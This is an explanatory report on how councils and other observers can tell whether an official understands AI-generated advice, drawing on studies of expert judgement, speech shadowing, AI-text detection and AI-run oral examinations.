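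Epistemic heed is meant to secure both benefits. A person who follows it forms her own view, then studies the system's opinion and the reasons and data behind it. She takes any disagreement seriously, since the system's opinion may well be better than hers. If the system is clearly superior, she will usually accept its opinion. Under pure deference, the system's opinion would replace her own reasons.

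One objection is that thinking a decision through wastes time when the system is right, because the decision stays the same. The principle's defenders reply that supporters of deference don't treat effort as a drawback either, since they would accept any amount of it to get a correct decision, and that people still walk for their health when driving would be quicker. That reply suits a private person better than an official with thirty files to handle, whose hours the town pays for. But the defenders were considering a perfect superintelligence, which never needs correcting. The principle is easier to justify with the fallible systems officials use today, because comparing the official's opinion with the system's can also expose mistakes.

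Naeem and Hauser ask for less. They think a person can use an AI system responsibly without noticing it at every moment, provided she would become aware if it stopped being reliable. Another of their characters, Amna, has an early version of the earpiece that often fails to mention doors. Her way of using the faulty device is reliable because she learns to believe it when it speaks and to draw no conclusions when it is silent.

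They say one can acquire this sensitivity either by learning how the system works and when it fails, or by using it for so long that a bad answer clashes with everything else one believes. Long use would work poorly for barrier heights because the water official doesn't get quick feedback, whereas Saira finds out that the earpiece has missed a table when she bumps into it.

Prior knowledge of the subject helps too. In one of Naeem and Hauser's examples, a cardiologist becomes suspicious of a surgical system because it recommends cutting a vein she was trained to treat with great care. Someone with only rough knowledge can catch obvious errors. For example, a person who knows the deep sea is dark will not believe that creatures there get their energy directly from sunlight, but might believe that they get it by eating certain rocks. Because of such cases, Naeem and Hauser recommend that only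 experts use expert systems. So although their view starts out less demanding than epistemic heed, it ends up requiring a good deal of understanding for a subject like flood defence.

Each position gives the council member something different to test:

| Position | What to test in the flood-barrier case |
|---|---|
| Defer to the more reliable adviser | How accurate the system has been on similar rivers, and whether the official copied the figure correctly. |
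| The official and the system understand together | How well the official answers with the laptop open, compared with the system alone. |
| Epistemic heed | What height the official had in mind before she consulted the system, and which of its reasons changed her mind. |
| Know when the adviser is reliable | Whether she would accept the system's figure for a river with only eight years of records, and what she would check first. |
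| Somebody in the chain understands | Who that person is, and whether they can explain without a system what the town would lose by building to 4.0 m. |
| The official must understand | Whether the official can explain that herself, without a system. |

A sensible council would probably combine some of these. For the 3.7 m estimate, only a named hydrologist needs to understand the calculation, as long as the official knows when to call her. The official should herself understand the reasons for the size of the margin and for the choice between a barrier, a reservoir and a school, because she is asking the council to make those choices. The law sometimes also requires a person to oversee an AI system (see "Records, disclosure and legal rules").

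### What AI developers say about reliance

Anthropic's published position is close to Naeem and Hauser's. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection", as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. It compares healthy dependence on AI to dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, which people can't easily check themselves. Such dependence is healthy only if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, Anthropic also requires that a qualified human be able to review Claude's recommendations about a person's health or finances.

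OpenAI sets out its aims in its Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, but should make those assumptions visible so the person can correct them. A system that did the same with the 0.5 m margin would make it harder for a decision-maker to relay its advice by accident. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet these standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated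 AI model guidelines*.

Both companies describe acceptable reliance mainly in terms of what is good for the user. An official who relays the 4.2 m figure might reflect on it carefully and still be happy to go on relaying, because it saves her a week's work. The residents behind the barrier, who don't use the system, might see it differently.

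## What observers go by and how often they are wrong

The residents behind the barrier and a council member with ten minutes for questions can't plant errors in the official's advice or test her without the system. They have to go by signs such as how readily she answers, her qualifications and whether other experts agree with her.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a person who pretends to be a doctor from one who really is. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) updates the question by asking how a layperson can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for the layperson to try to settle the issue herself, because the experts' training gives them too large an advantage. Goldman and the philosophers who followed him therefore look for ways to judge the experts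 instead.

In one of Goldman's examples, a driver sits in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. She has some reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. An official with an advisory system is more like a blindfolded man with a sharp-eyed friend whispering in his ear. His descriptions may be correct, so the driver learns little about the cars from seeing the blindfold, but a lot about the man. Goldman mostly wants to know whom to believe, so a council that wants to know what its official understands has to use Goldman's evidence a little differently.

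### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things that a layperson can go by:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree
- what people who can judge experts think of them, including their degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

AI advisory systems weaken the evidence from a person's arguments more than any other evidence observers use. Goldman accepts that laypeople often can't follow an expert's reasoning, but thinks they can notice which expert answers the other's objections and which one only repeats the original claim. He also warns that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Preparing an official for every likely objection used to take a good coach and plenty of time, but a chatbot can now do it in a few minutes.

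Agreement between experts is weak evidence unless they judged the matter at least partly independently. As Goldman points out, a disciple who believes whatever his guru says adds nothing to the guru's opinion. If three consultants endorse the 4.2 m barrier after putting the same question to the same system, the council has heard something close to one opinion. The council may not know this, because each consultant will probably present the opinion as their own.

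Credentials are more reliable evidence if they were earned through supervised exams. An engineering degree from 1995 shows that the official could once do certain calculations without AI, but not that she still can or that she understood this memo. A recent qualification based on coursework written at home is weaker evidence. In the programming course described in the section on dependence, the quality of students' submitted code was almost unrelated to how well they could answer questions about it.

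Interests and biases are weak evidence of understanding, since an honest official with nothing to gain from the barrier may still only be relaying the advice. They matter more when the council is deciding whether to believe the recommendation, and it now has to consider the interests of the system's supplier as well as the official's.

Goldman is fairly optimistic about track records. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. A water official's predictions are harder to check because large floods are rare. Any success she has had since she began using the AI system is also partly due to the system, so a council that wants to judge her alone should look at her record from before then.

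Evidence from the official's past has therefore kept the most value, and a council could collect it before the meeting. The official's statements at the meeting make the strongest impression, but their value as evidence has fallen the most.

### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment on how much a speaker's manner can sway an audience. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the education of doctors. The actor knew nothing about the subject, and they had coached him to fill the lecture with contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes, and to answer questions the same way. The audience of 11 psychiatrists, psychologists and social-work educators gave him mostly favourable ratings, as did 44 other people who watched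 a recording. Nobody spotted the hoax, and one person claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Naftulin and his colleagues had no comparison lecture by a real expert, and their audience knew little about game theory. Most of the questionnaire was about delivery, such as whether the lecturer used enough examples and seemed interested in his subject. The lecturer was entertaining, so favourable answers to those questions may have been correct. In a 2014 study, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to students, who also rated the lecture highly but did not believe they had learned much from it.

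Other researchers varied the content and the delivery of lectures separately. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982 and concluded that an expressive delivery greatly improved students' ratings but had little effect on how much they learned, while better content did the reverse. A council member's feeling that the official "did well" is therefore probably based largely on her delivery.

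Relayed advice is in one way harder to detect than the nonsense in Dr Fox's lecture, which a game theorist in the audience would have caught within minutes. An official who relays a good explanation of the 4.2 m figure may say nothing false, so even a hydrologist listening carefully may find no mistake.

### Words through an earpiece

Dr Fox was at least partly improvising, but in the late 1970s Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments, began to study conversations in which one person said only what another told them to. He used speech shadowing, in which a person repeats words heard through a hidden earpiece. People can do this with unfamiliar speech in their own language at a delay of about a quarter of a second. Milgram called the combination of one person's words and another's body a "cyranoid", after Cyrano de Bergerac, who gives a handsome but inarticulate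 man the words to court Roxane.

Milgram died in 1984 without publishing this work. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) reconstructs it from his archive and a talk he recorded that year. In one pilot study, 20 adults each talked with someone who was repeating Milgram's words. Afterwards, none agreed with a statement that the person had merely been repeating radio messages.

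In another pilot, panels of teachers interviewed boys aged 11 and 12, who sometimes spoke for themselves and sometimes repeated Milgram's answers. No teacher worked out that the boys were repeating someone else's answers. One noticed an earpiece but took it for a hearing aid. The teachers put one boy's knowledge of art at eighth-grade level when he spoke for himself and at twelfth-grade level when he spoke for Milgram. In social studies he rose only from ninth grade to tenth, although Milgram was a professor of psychology. Milgram had hoped for questions about Freud or Darwin, but some of the teachers stuck to fractions and parts of speech.

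The teachers couldn't discover how much the boy's source knew because they asked only what they thought a boy could answer. Likewise, if the council member asks the official only simple questions, out of politeness or because he knows no others, her answers won't show whether she understands the advice.

Milgram reported selected remarks instead of analysing the interviews systematically, and the pilot with adults had no comparison group, so Corti and his supervisor, Alex Gillespie, repeated both studies with proper comparisons. In the first, 40 people each talked for ten minutes with the same man, who spoke for himself with half of them and repeated a woman's words with the other half. When he was repeating her words, 17 of 20 people agreed that he had spoken his own thoughts, compared with 19 of 20 when he had. Nobody in either group thought he was repeating radio messages.

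In the other study, 72 adults in small panels interviewed either a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor. Each interviewee spoke for himself in some interviews and repeated the other's words in others. One person in each of the four groups of 18 agreed that the interviewee was repeating radio messages. Two of these four people were right and two were wrong, so suspicion was equally common whether the interviewee was repeating someone else's words or speaking for himself.

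The panels' opinions of the interviewees depended heavily on who seemed to be talking. Corti had independent readers score the panels' written comments for intelligence from −1 to +1. Comments on the boy's answers averaged 0.68 when he gave them himself, but −0.37 when the professor repeated them. People apparently compare an answer with what they expect from the speaker. So a council may never question a qualified engineer who relays a good answer on safety margins, yet suspect a young clerk who worked out the same answer alone.

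One participant came close to asking the right question, which is whether the boy understood his own answers. After interviewing him while he was repeating the professor's words, the participant wrote that the boy could use big words but might not know "what they meant in context". An observer could have this doubt without knowing how the boy was getting his answers.

### When the words come from a chatbot

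In *A truly human interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden person with a chatbot. A researcher in the next room typed what the participant said into the chatbot and read its replies into a microphone, and a woman sitting opposite the participant repeated them. Other participants saw the chatbot's replies as text on a screen.

In the first of three experiments, each participant questioned a chatbot and a human at the same time. Participants knew that one was a chatbot and tried to pick out the human. All 21 who read the replies chose correctly, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two women speak them. People could easily recognise the chatbots of the time when they were looking for one and had a human to compare it with.

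People did much worse without that comparison. In the second experiment, Corti and Gillespie told participants that they would meet either someone conveying a chatbot's words or someone pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from the chatbot. Of the 30 people who read them on a screen, 11 thought a human had made them up, compared with 22 of the 28 who heard them from a woman in the room. Evidently, being told that a machine might be supplying the words did not stop most listeners from attributing them to the speaker. Odd answers did not help either, since someone imitating a chatbot well would also give them.

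The third experiment is the closest to a council meeting, because nobody mentioned chatbots beforehand. Participants expected to spend ten minutes getting to know another volunteer. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies on a screen said they felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who had sat opposite a person.

Although a person was speaking the chatbot's words, 15 of those 20 people suspected that the woman had been acting or following a script. Most had correctly noticed that the words didn't seem to be hers, though they were wrong about where the words came from. That is a rather good result for an observer who wants to judge understanding, because someone reciting a script may not understand it, whoever wrote it.

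The experiment gave participants a lot to notice. The replies came after average delays of about 4 to 6 seconds, which is a long silence between strangers. The chatbots were also poor at conversation. One of them, Cleverbot, built its replies from things people had typed to it before and had no consistent identity, so the researchers had to give it a fixed name, job and home town. A current language model would stay on the subject, and "Why better AI advisers make the difference harder to see" covers how quickly it can answer. Participants also knew they were in a psychology laboratory, where people tend to expect tricks.

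Their other guesses show the danger of relying on such signs. Four people thought the study was about talking to someone shy, and three thought it was about disabilities such as autism or a speech impairment. Many officials who understand their subject pause for five seconds before answering or speak in an odd rhythm. An observer who took these habits as signs of relaying would be unfair to those officials, and would still miss someone who relayed advice confidently from a faster system.

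In a more recent study, *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 17 people with some experience of research interviews each lead an interview alongside a second interviewer. The second interviewer was a member of the research team who asked follow-up questions written by a modern language model, GPT-4o. The participants gave their opinion of those questions before learning where they came from. The paper doesn't report how many had suspected anything, so it doesn't show how often people notice a language model's involvement.

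Their study shows that a person can pass on a language model's words in a live conversation. But the colleague still used some judgment, because they chose which of the model's questions to ask and when, and could edit them. Asking a sensible follow-up question is also less likely to reveal that someone is relaying than answering one, so an official who relayed answers for ten minutes would be taking a much bigger risk.

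### Who can mark the answers

The observers so far were all strangers to the speaker, and most were laypeople in the subject. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose idea of interactional expertise came up in the section on understanding, tested specialists as judges. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes two such tests, in which Collins himself was the person being judged.

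In the earlier test, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins, and tried to identify his. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. A *Nature* news report carried the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and the result is easily misreported as most of the judges picking him. Two judges guessing at random would both pick Collins one time in four, so the main evidence is that the other seven found no difference they trusted.

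Collins insists that this was not a hoax. He had spent years among these physicists and claims that his answers showed real understanding, even though he couldn't do the calculations. If he is right, he differed from Dr Fox, who understood nothing, and the judges' only mistake was failing to detect that he had never worked as a physicist.

In similar tests by Collins and his colleagues, blind people are much better at passing as sighted to sighted questioners than sighted people are at passing as blind to blind questioners. Collins thinks this is because blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time listening to the blind. Questioners can therefore catch pretenders, at least when the pretenders haven't had years of practice with the language.

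For the later test, in 2015, a physicist wrote eight new questions, and nine people answered them, including Collins. Markers gave each answer between 1 point ("does not know") and 4 points ("knows"), so totals could run from 8 to 32. They saw the answers in random order. The average totals were:

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
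|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists' average marks for their own colleagues and for the social scientists differed by 10 points. The two ordinary social scientists gave both groups identical marks and ranked Collins slightly above everyone else. Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool, because all experts look the same to them.

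Being a scientist was not enough to judge well either. Two physicists from another university, with different specialities, also marked the answers. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave every group between 17 and 19, which is hardly better than marking at random.

The samples are tiny. The claim about the public rests on two social scientists and eight questions, and another pair might have done better. The pattern is still plausible, because a person who doesn't know the right answer can compare only style, length and confidence. It also suggests that a council member with no training in hydrology is in the same position as the markers in the last column.

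The council could therefore record the official's answers and ask a hydrologist to mark them, ideally mixed with other people's answers. This would cost little. But the official would have to answer in the room without help, because a system could write answers that also satisfy the hydrologist.

An observer who knows a little can also reject a correct answer because his knowledge is out of date, a mistake a complete novice can't make. When Collins marked the answers himself, he gave his own 28 points and the specialists' only 23. He disagreed with them, for example, about why a future detector should go underground. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air above, which had been the accepted view when he was close to the field. Physicists had since decided that small ripples in the ground were the more serious problem, which Collins learned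 only after many inquiries. A council member who worked on flood defences fifteen years ago might reject a correct answer in the same way, and with more confidence than his colleagues.

Specialists also know things about each other that aren't written down. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming that bursts of gamma rays coincided with gravitational waves he had detected years before. To an outsider, the paper looks as if it could win a Nobel prize. When Collins asked physicists what they thought of it, he found that none of them had read it, because Weber's reputation had fallen so far that they ignored him. Similarly, a water official who regularly talks with engineers would know whose flood estimates tend to be too high, while someone who has only read an AI summary of the published reports probably wouldn't.

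### Recognising AI-written text

Many observers try to judge whether the words sound like AI, which seems easier. Megan Mitton, the New Brunswick member, did this when she said she had heard "lots of examples" of AI-sounding speeches. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Most results were close to chance, and people did worst with text, where only 2 of 24 results were reliably better than guessing.

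In the studies closest to the council's problem, people judged whether AI had written personal statements, academic manuscripts and essays, which readers normally use to assess the writer's competence. The average accuracy was 58%. Suppose that 20 of 100 speeches in a legislature are AI-written and that a member correctly identifies 58% of each kind. She will label about 45 speeches as AI-written, and about 12 of those will be. If she had picked 45 speeches at random, she would have caught about 9.

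The results may slightly understate people's ability. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges in each study rather than the number of texts they judged, so a study with very few judges could hardly ever count as better than guessing. In one such study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, so some individuals may well be good at this. Ramos also searched only one database and screened only the 1,200 most relevant of more than 22,000 records.

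A warning may help people recognize AI. In a study of 21 women that Ramos includes, participants who knew their conversation partner might be an AI system identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence, and it fits poorly with the chatbot experiment in which a warning did little for people facing a human speaker.

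Readers in several of the studies also thought that the AI-written documents were better than the human ones. Ramos concludes that selectors should stop treating polished writing as a sign of a good candidate and look for facts that they can check. He adds that wealthier applicants could always pay somebody to polish their statements. The same advice would suit a council reading the official's memo, because good prose now says very little about the person who signed it. ("Records, disclosure and legal rules" discusses software that claims to recognise AI text.)

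Even an observer who could always recognize AI prose would learn only that the official had used a system, not whether she understood what it wrote.

### Asking the person

The observer could simply ask the official whether she understands the recommendation, but even honest people tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because people discovered gaps as they wrote. People can easily mistake familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it works. The illusion was much weaker for the plots of films and for facts such as the names of capital cities, where people can usually tell whether they know the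 answer.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same illusion about public policies in 2013. People rated their own understanding of a policy lower after being asked to explain in detail how it would produce its effects, but not after being asked to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. An official who is asked why she favours 4.2 m can list the system's reasons and feel as sure as before. If she is asked how a new housing estate upstream makes the river rise faster, she may notice that she doesn't know.

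Using AI seems to make such self-assessments worse, or at least no better. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their results less accurately. So an official with technical knowledge of the system may still misjudge how well she has done with it.

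These participants were estimating a score they had earned with ChatGPT, not judging what they understood. Shaw and Nave's finding that people with a chatbot were more confident has a similar limitation. Neither study asked people to predict how they would do without AI, which is what a council would need to know about dependence.

People can also be wrong about how much a system helps them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced programmers work on real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. Newer tools may well save time, but the programmers were wrong even about work they had just finished. An official who says that the system saves her a week, or that she could easily manage without it, may be just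 as mistaken.

An admission of ignorance is probably more useful than a claim to understand. If the official tells the council that she can explain the 1% level but doesn't know where the 0.5 m margin comes from, she has looked for gaps in her understanding and found one, and she has little reason to invent it. The council also learns what to ask the hydrologist.

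## Questioning people about their own decisions

The council will learn more by questioning the official about the recommendation than by asking whether she understands it, since she may overestimate how well she understands the barrier. Teachers have a similar problem with students' work. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a New York University course whose students handed in thoughtful analyses of their projects, but many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work when the teachers questioned them in class.

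A finished document can hide this gap because its author had time and help to write it and chose what to put in. In a live conversation, the council member can choose each question after hearing the last answer, so the official can't easily prepare for all of them. He can also follow up when an answer is vague. Someone could say "the margin allows for uncertainty" without knowing what is uncertain, and asking "uncertainty about what?" will usually show whether they know.

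All of this assumes that the official is answering alone. "Why better AI advisers make the difference harder to see" covers hidden help.

### Five kinds of question

The member should ask questions that the memo leaves open, and there are at least five kinds. "What height do you recommend, and why?" is a poor question because the official can answer it from the memo.

One kind of question asks for the reason behind a particular choice. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) includes instructions for an AI examiner that questions students about their essays. Its sample question asks why the student chose one method over another, and is useful because it calls for a comparison. Suppose the member asks why the margin is 0.5 m rather than 0.3 m. "It allows for waves and for error in the estimate" is a weak answer, because it would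 justify 0.3 m equally well. A strong answer might be, "Waves there reach about 0.2 m, and with only 38 years of records the 3.7 m could easily be 0.3 m too low. If we had a longer record, I'd accept less." Here the official explains the size of the margin using facts about the river and says which of them would change it.

The member can also change a condition and ask what follows. For example, the member might ask what would happen if the farmers across the river built their own flood bank. A relayer might reply that the town would welcome any extra protection, which sounds sensible but is wrong. An official who understands might say, "Water that now spreads over their fields would stay in the river, so it would rise higher on our side. We'd need a new estimate." She doesn't have to know how much higher. Her answer is evidence that she understands because the memo doesn't cover the farmers'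 bank, and a common-sense guess would probably be wrong.

Questions about where the reasoning stops holding are harder to ask well, because a chatbot will list the limitations of anything. If the member asks when the 3.7 m figure would mislead the council, the official might say that every estimate has its limits and that she will keep this one under review. That is true of any estimate, so it doesn't show whether she understands this one. A better answer would be, "It would mislead you if trees jammed under the new bridge. The figure comes from past river levels, and the bridge wasn't there for most of them. With a jam, an ordinary flood could go over the top." In this answer, the official has found a particular assumption and explained how it could fail.

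The member could instead offer her a bad argument and see whether she finds the mistake. He might say that his neighbour has lived by the river for 40 years and never seen it get near 3.7 m, so the figure must be too high. "I understand his concern, but the experts are confident" is a weak answer, because she could say the same to someone with a good objection. A strong answer is that even if the chance is exactly 1% a year, 40 years will pass without such a flood about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ is 0.67), so the neighbour's experience is roughly what she would expect. She could say "more likely than not" instead of working out the number.

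She also shouldn't get credit for politely agreeing with the neighbour. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes typed exams in which an AI interviewer asks students to defend a position, and students get no credit for simply conceding a counterargument.

Finally, the member can ask what she could learn next week that would make her withdraw the recommendation. An answer like "If the survey finds deep gravel under the site, water will come up behind the barrier however high we build it, and I'd look at the reservoir again" shows she knows what the recommendation depends on, and gives the council something to check. "If new evidence emerged, we would of course look at it again" does neither, because it doesn't say what that evidence would be.

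How much help the official needs also matters. In Challen and Zilles's exams, students get full credit for a point they make after a general prompt, such as "can you say more?", and partial credit if the interviewer has to ask about it specifically. They get none for repeating what the interviewer supplied. If the member asks "is that because of the bridge?" and the official says yes, the idea was the member's, but it is easy to credit the official with it. When Challen and Zilles reviewed transcripts from their own course, they found they had to make sure the grading credited only the students' ideas.

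### Beginners and their own programs

The best evidence on this kind of questioning comes from programming courses, where teachers can compare students' work with their explanations of it. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) asked students in an online beginners' course in Finland short written questions about a program they had just submitted. About a third got at least one question wrong about the first exercise, which was to write a function that combines a musical note with its pitch.

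Of the 71 people whose programs passed all the tests, 70 could name the function's two inputs, but 19 couldn't say where their values came from. In a later exercise, the program had to print a countdown for three rockets. Several people said the inner loop printed "Lift off!", although that line was outside the loop.

*Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) separates knowing a program's text from knowing what it does when it runs and what it is for. A student can name the inputs by knowing only the text. Similarly, the water official can say that the margin is 0.5 m just by remembering it, so a member who quizzes her on the figures in her memo will probably be too easily satisfied.

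The one-third figure may exaggerate the problem. Answers earned almost no marks and the software accepted anything people typed, so some people may not have tried. But right answers correlated more strongly with later success on the course than a working program did, which suggests that the questions measured something real. The course ran in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so people can evidently hand in working programs they don't understand without a chatbot's help.

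### An AI examiner for a whole course

The section on dependence mentioned the programming course in which Sarne and colleagues let 247 students use AI and then had an AI examiner question them. The questioning counted for most of the grade. The course was on operating systems, ran at Bar-Ilan University in Israel in spring 2026 and had three exercises. An examination went like this:

1. Before each exercise, the system drew up topics for questions, such as whether the code checks for a particular failure. Staff removed about 15% of them as unfair or too easy.
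2. The student sat at a locked-down computer in an unattended room with two cameras. The screen showed the student's own code beside the conversation.
3. An AI examiner asked three questions about specific lines, and the student typed the answers. The student had 16 minutes, and the clock stopped while the examiner prepared its next question.
4. The examiner scored each answer from 1 to 5. An answer earned a 5 for explaining what the code did and why, a 3 for explaining only what it did, and a 1 for contradicting the code or failing to explain it. Good answers led to harder questions and poor ones to easier questions.
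5. A second AI grader marked the whole conversation without direct access to the code, and a third marked the code without seeing the conversation. The oral score made up 75% of the grade and the code quality score 25%.

One student had written a function that received a signal and did nothing with it, leaving all the printing to another part of the program. The examiner asked why the function didn't print the result itself. The student gave sensible practical reasons, such as keeping track of how many signals had arrived, but missed the main one, that printing from inside such a function isn't safe. The answer earned a 3. The student did better on the next two questions and ended with a score of 91.

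The system ran 546 sittings, and Sarne and colleagues based their main analysis on the 216 students with usable results for the third exercise. Oral scores correlated with students' average grades (0.419, 95% confidence interval 0.294 to 0.523) but not with the quality of their code (−0.073, interval −0.205 to 0.063). The questions separated students whose programs seemed equally good. On the second exercise, over 99% of the examined students scored at least 90 out of 100 on the automatic tests of their programs, but their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93.

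Two students' examinations show why it is a mistake to judge understanding by who or what seems to have written the code. One student handed in code with strong signs of AI, including the same pattern repeated across four files, but could explain why a program can read its standard input only once and went through a chain of six commands step by step. The system gave an oral score of 92. Another student couldn't explain a "break" statement, which ends a loop, and claimed the loop would keep running. The student then asked for a different question and said they hadn't written that line. The system gave a 69 and passed the case to staff.

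A teacher judging the code by its appearance would have penalised the student who could explain it. The system recorded that student as the author, but it judges authorship mainly by whether students talk about the code as if they had worked on it. Someone who had studied AI-written code closely would probably pass that test too. The score of 69 is also surprisingly generous for a student who was wrong about a basic line of their own script, when the median oral scores on the three exercises were between 80 and 88. Anyone using such a score to decide who understands would need to choose the pass mark carefully.

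Sarne and colleagues set five criteria for success before they extracted the data, and the results met four. The unmet criterion was that students who expected automatic tests to decide their grade would do better on those tests than students who expected the AI oral examination. Both groups had a median of 100, so the tests could not show a difference. The unmet criterion is therefore almost no evidence about whether the oral examination works.

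A much bigger problem is that no human examiner marked the same students independently, so it isn't clear how often one would have disagreed with the system. Teaching assistants read samples and thought them sound, but didn't measure how often they agreed. Five students appealed against their oral scores, and the assistants upheld all five. Average grades are also a poor proxy for understanding, because they partly reflect diligence and skill at exams.

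One examination is also an unreliable way to judge anybody's understanding. Students' oral scores on two different exercises correlated at only 0.313. Human examiners may do no better, since Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which two five-minute examinations by staff correlated at 0.34. The AI grader gave nearly the same marks when it regraded a conversation, so most of the variation must come from the questions, the student's answers on the day or real differences in the student's understanding of the two programs. Averaging a student's two scores raised the correlation with grades to 0.468. A council would likewise do better to question its official at several meetings than to decide after one.

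### Examinations by voice and in groups

In oral examinations run by Ipeirotis and Rizakos, an AI voice questioned 36 students in one term and 37 in the next about their own projects and a case from the course. The examinations averaged 22 minutes in the first term and 30 in the second. Three language models from different companies then marked each transcript on five points, read one another's reasons and marked it again.

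In the first term, all three graders initially gave the same mark only 29% of the time, and Gemini's average total was 16.3 out of 20 while Claude's was 13.0. After the graders exchanged reasons, they agreed exactly 74% of the time. In the second term, exact agreement rose from 49% before the exchange to 86% after it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the graders changed their marks because of the evidence, but admit that the graders may simply have moved toward one another. Three graders who have read the same arguments can also agree on a wrong mark.

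The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 of the first term's examinations. The instructor was at first about as lenient as Gemini, but accepted most of the other models' stricter marks after reading the passages they had cited. This suggests the models had noticed things the instructor missed, but the instructor may also have been persuaded by well-written justifications. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the instructor had seen the models' reasons before accepting their marks.

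Council members make some of the same mistakes as the AI voice. In the first term, the AI asked two or more questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns. Someone asked several questions together can answer the easiest one and ignore the rest. The AI also reworded questions when students asked it to repeat them, which sometimes changed the question. Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a check that cut the share of turns with multiple questions to 11%. A council member can get the same benefit by writing down questions and reading them out one at a time.

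In Barba and Stegner's *The Conversational Exam* (2026), human examiners tested 58 engineering students in two days. Groups of five or six sat around a table for half an hour. Each student drew a question from a bag, then wrote code on a shared screen while explaining it aloud. For every question, the examiners had one page with the expected answer, a hint, an easier version for students who struggled and a harder follow-up for those who didn't. In the follow-ups, the examiners often changed a condition, for example by asking what would happen if a matrix weren't symmetric.

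Barba and Stegner say it was clear who had engaged with the course, and that nobody can fake a live performance. They didn't compare their marks with any other measure, so this is only their impression. Students were allowed to use AI for some purposes, such as explaining an error message, and a member of staff watched their screens for forbidden uses, so the format depended partly on supervision. The prepared page is still a good idea, and a council could copy it at almost no cost.

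### How questioning goes wrong

An official who understands the barrier may still answer badly because she is nervous. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites experiments in which being watched while writing code raised job candidates' stress and made them perform worse. In the New York course, 83% of the first term's survey respondents and 63% of the second's found the AI examination more stressful than a written one. This was partly because the AI treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call and asked "Are you there?" while students were thinking. A council member should start with an easy question and then allow some silence while the official thinks.

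People who understand a decision may also struggle to explain it in a second language. One international student in New York said the difficulty was often "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than the material. People who stutter or think slowly have similar trouble. Sarne and colleagues let students type their answers in Hebrew or English. The council could give the official a few minutes to write an answer in the room, which would help her without letting her consult anyone.

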